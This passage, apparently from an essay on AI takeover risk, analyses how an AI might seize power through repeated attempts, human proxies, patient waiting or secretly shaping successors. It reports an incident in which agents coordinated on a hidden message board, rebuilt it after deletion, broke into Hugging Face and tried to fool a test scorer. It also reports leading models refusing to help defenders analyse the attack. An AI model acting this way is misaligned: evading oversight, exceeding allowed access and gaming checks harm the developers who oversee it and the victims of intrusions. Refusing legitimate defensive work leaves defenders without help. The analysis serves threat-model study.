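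Hitler got a second chance because the court that convicted him of treason in 1924 gave him the minimum sentence, and he was free by Christmas. Rawlings got his because other soldiers broke him out of prison. Both men survived failure because of what other people did, so d depends partly on circumstance.

It is hard to say whether d would be lower for an AI. Deleting one copy doesn't destroy the others, and a copy that had escaped to other computers could carry on. But a company can delete or retrain every copy it holds, and people who had defeated an AI's bid for power would have little reason to be lenient. The formula also keeps p fixed, although both sides would learn from each failure. The AI might plan better next time, and its opponents would no longer doubt that it was dangerous.

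### Copies that fail together

Copies of one AI system have had the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten copies plotting in ten countries would probably not be ten independent attempts.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the system's approach contains a fatal flaw, such as a wrong idea of how officers react when a machine approaches them, and that each copy has a 50 per cent chance of success if there is no flaw. Any single copy then succeeds 10 per cent of the time, as before, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is only 20 per cent instead of 65. Trying one copy after another doesn't help, because the first failure makes a flaw more likely and cuts the next copy's chance to under 6 per cent.

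The evidence for shared mistakes comes mostly from less dramatic tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems write, protect and test, describes a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. According to another study the paper cites, models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

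Those were different models, and copies of one model should be even more alike. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how this kind of similarity affects people who apply for loans or jobs. If two banks' software makes the same errors, an applicant wrongly rejected by one bank gains much less than he might expect by trying the other.

An AI could instruct its copies to try different plans, as a sensible plotter would after a failure, but this wouldn't help with a mistake that none of the copies could recognise.

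Shared weaknesses can also help an attacker, because a state's defences may have them too. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that when developers train smaller models to imitate a large one, the large model's exploitable defects can pass to all of them unnoticed. Suppose a state has five safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all five fail together one time in 100,000. If they all rely on systems with the same defect, they might fail together nearly one time in ten. A single attempt is therefore more dangerous when the defending AI systems are similar, although similarity among the attacking systems makes repeated attempts less useful.

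### Backing several leaders

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls its plan for human proxies a "portfolio approach". With this approach, the AI wouldn't need to know in advance which proxy would succeed. In the Music Lab experiment, it was very hard to predict which song would become the most popular, but an investor with a share in all 48 wouldn't have needed to predict it.

Ten leaders with a 10 per cent chance each would again give the AI a 65 per cent chance that at least one took power, if their chances were independent. Leaders in the same country wouldn't have independent chances, because they would depend on the same economy and army. In Germany in 1928, for example, ten Hitlers would probably have done little better than one. The AI could reduce this problem by choosing leaders in different countries, if a small or distant country was of any use to it.

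Each additional leader is also another person who could expose the scheme. Suppose each one has a 10 per cent chance of taking power and, separately, a 5 per cent chance of exposing the whole plan, which would ruin it. With one leader, the AI succeeds 9.5 per cent of the time. With ten, it succeeds about 39 per cent of the time, which is close to the maximum. With fifty, at least one leader would almost certainly take power if the plan stayed secret, but someone would probably expose it first, so the AI's chance falls to about 8 per cent. The AI could benefit from backing more leaders if they didn't know about each other, or didn't know that an AI was behind them.

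The author expects recruits to be easy to find, since some people already wreck their own lives under the influence of chatbots. He concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, and they don't seem likely to make successful dictators. One commenter on the essay suggested, more plausibly, that a likeable AI could win the loyalty of several talented people and coordinate them. Conspirators often fail because they can't trust each other, and a group that trusted the AI as an intermediary could avoid some of that problem.

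The author thinks an AI would first try to win over the leaders of AI companies. One of them could give it far more than an ordinary follower could, because businesses everywhere run code that these companies' models wrote, and almost a billion people talk to their chatbots. The AI would then be relying on one very well-placed person instead of spreading its risk across many people.

### Waiting for a better moment

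Waiting can be safer than trying repeatedly, because someone who only waits has no failures to survive and may give nobody a reason to stop him. Lenin spent most of the decade before 1917 waiting abroad, where he wrote and quarrelled with other socialists but made no attempt to seize power in Russia.

Critics argue that a plotter's need for an opening limits the chance of success, and being able to wait can raise that limit. If an opening occurs in 5 per cent of years, a plotter who must act this year has at most a 5 per cent chance of success. One who can wait 20 years has a 64 per cent chance of seeing an opening, and an able plotter might well use it.

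An AI might not have 20 years, because companies keep replacing their systems. The formula for repeated attempts also works here, with p as the yearly chance of an opening and d as the chance that the AI loses its position in a year without one. If d is 10 per cent, the AI has a 34 per cent chance of meeting an opening before it loses its position. If d is 50 per cent, the chance is under 10 per cent. In either case, the AI still has to win once the opening comes.

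*Making deals with early schemers* examines this problem for an AI that secretly works against its developers but has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. Waiting would help it only if a successor willing to further its goals took power or helped a later one do so.

The essay considers three ways this might happen and finds problems with each. The successor might happen to have similar goals, but developers could make this less likely by changing the training data between versions. It might reward the older AI for its help, but the two can't reach an agreement before the successor exists. Or the older AI might secretly shape its successor's goals during training. But it would have to do better than its own developers, who had failed to give it the goals they wanted, while hiding what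 it was doing.

Lenin didn't have this problem. At 47 he was still the same man, with much the same aims, as he had been at 37.

An AI in this position might prefer to bargain with people. In an invented example from the essay, the early AI has a 1 per cent chance of dominating the future if it sabotages its developers' work, and none if it cooperates. Its cooperation would raise humanity's chance of staying in control from 50 to 90 per cent. Humans would gain enough from this to offer the AI something it valued far more than its 1 per cent chance, but it would have to believe they would keep their promise.

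*Can the AI afford to wait* argues that waiting is risky for an AI with strange goals, so a system that understood this might also try to seize power early, while it was less capable. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of success today and a 50 per cent chance in a year should wait only if it has at least a 20 per cent chance of still being in place, with the same goals, by then. Hurried attempts by weaker systems would fail more often than patient ones, and each failure would warn people about the next attempt.

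Fear of being switched off could increase the pressure on an AI to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects them to try to shut it down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this situation. An AI that does nothing risks being shut down, while one that confronts humans accepts some loss and is then safe. But the model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, so it leaves out the main reason to wait, which is that an attempt made too early would probably fail.

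Defenders of the usurper argument have two good replies. The first is that an AI might gain power while it waited, because people might put it in charge of increasingly important work. But much of that authority might go to its successors, which again raises the problem that their goals might differ from its own.

The other reply is that an AI could create its own opening. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that plotters can push a stable society into instability, and that much of Lenin's writing is advice on how to do it. If an AI with an even chance of losing its position each year could raise the yearly chance of an opening from 5 to 30 per cent, its chance of getting one before it lost its position would rise from under 10 to 46 per cent. Lenin's career is poor evidence that this works, since he played no part in the tsar's fall. An AI that stirred up a crisis would also give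 people more chances to catch it than one that waited quietly.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a very difficult cybersecurity test, not to gain power, but the incident is evidence about how well many agents can act together and what happens when people find out.

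OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent running out of computing budget handed its work to a fresh agent, which assigned jobs to the others, so the project continued after the first agent's run ended.

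According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents divided the work among themselves and sometimes put the group's needs ahead of their own tasks. They also got in each other's way, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. If human conspirators recruited 700 people in under a week, someone would probably inform the authorities.

The agents also shared a large mistake. They already had a way to work out the correct answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. The version of the scorer that OpenAI was using made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents had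 got their belief from published descriptions of the test and spread it on the message board, so hundreds of agents working together repeated the error instead of correcting it.

At first, people's response did little to stop the agents. OpenAI staff noticed some of the forbidden communication in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board, and within days the agents had a new one. On 19 July, a security alert led to an investigation that uncovered what the agents were doing. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model chiefly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs.

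In the formula, d was close to zero for about ten weeks, because hardly anyone understood what was happening, and then rose sharply. A patient AI would want to stay in the early period for as long as possible. OpenAI says the security standards it later introduced have caused great cost and delays to its research. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), however, the company says its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to this incident alone, because it had also concluded that another unreleased model posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

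Cotra notes that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and she expects future groups could do it better. She fears that such a group might hide inside an AI company, recruit newer models as they arrive and try to align them with its own interests. If that worked, replacement would strengthen the group, whereas *Making deals with early schemers* expects replacement to end such plans. The incident gives her view some support, because OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another. But the agents were mostly copies of one model taking the same test, and a newer model with different training might be harder to win over.

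### When the defenders have AI too

Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face defended itself by analysing the attack with a Chinese AI model that anyone can download. The leading American models had refused to process the data because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker.

Skill in a contest counts only relative to the opponent's. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin explains one consequence, which he calls the paradox of skill. Where both skill and luck decide results, luck becomes more important as skill improves, because the best competitors usually become more alike. *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2012) gives his example of the men's Olympic marathon. Between 1932 and 2008 the winning time fell by about 25 minutes, while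 the gap between the winner and the runner in 20th place shrank from 40 minutes to 9. A winner who had lost ten minutes to bad luck would have finished behind the 20th-place runner in 2008, but about half an hour ahead of him in 1932.

Suppose a usurper starts three points behind because the government has the army, the police and the law on its side. Each side's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the usurper wins if his combined advantage in skill and luck exceeds three points. An AI that is six points more skilled than the officials it faces wins 98 per cent of the time. If an equally skilled AI helps the officials, the usurping AI wins less than 2 per cent of the time, and only when it is much luckier than they are.

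Critics who compare power to an efficient market make the same point about rivals, but persistence matters even between equals. If only one failure in ten ended the campaign, an AI with just under a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have about a 15 per cent chance of eventually winning.

Nobody knows how large the gap would be. AI companies learn from one another, and OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to match its own agents soon. If that continues, the strongest systems may be as closely matched as modern marathon runners. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself might instead pull far ahead, and then the paradox of skill wouldn't apply to its system.

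Defenders also need an AI they can use and trust. A copy of the rogue system would probably think of the same plans, which would make it a good guard, but it might also share the rogue system's goals and help it. A system from another company is less likely to help the attacker, though it might not anticipate the attack. After the July break-in, a co-founder of Hugging Face said that defenders need access to nearly the best models within hours or even minutes. Officials facing a coup would have no more time than that to decide which AI to trust.
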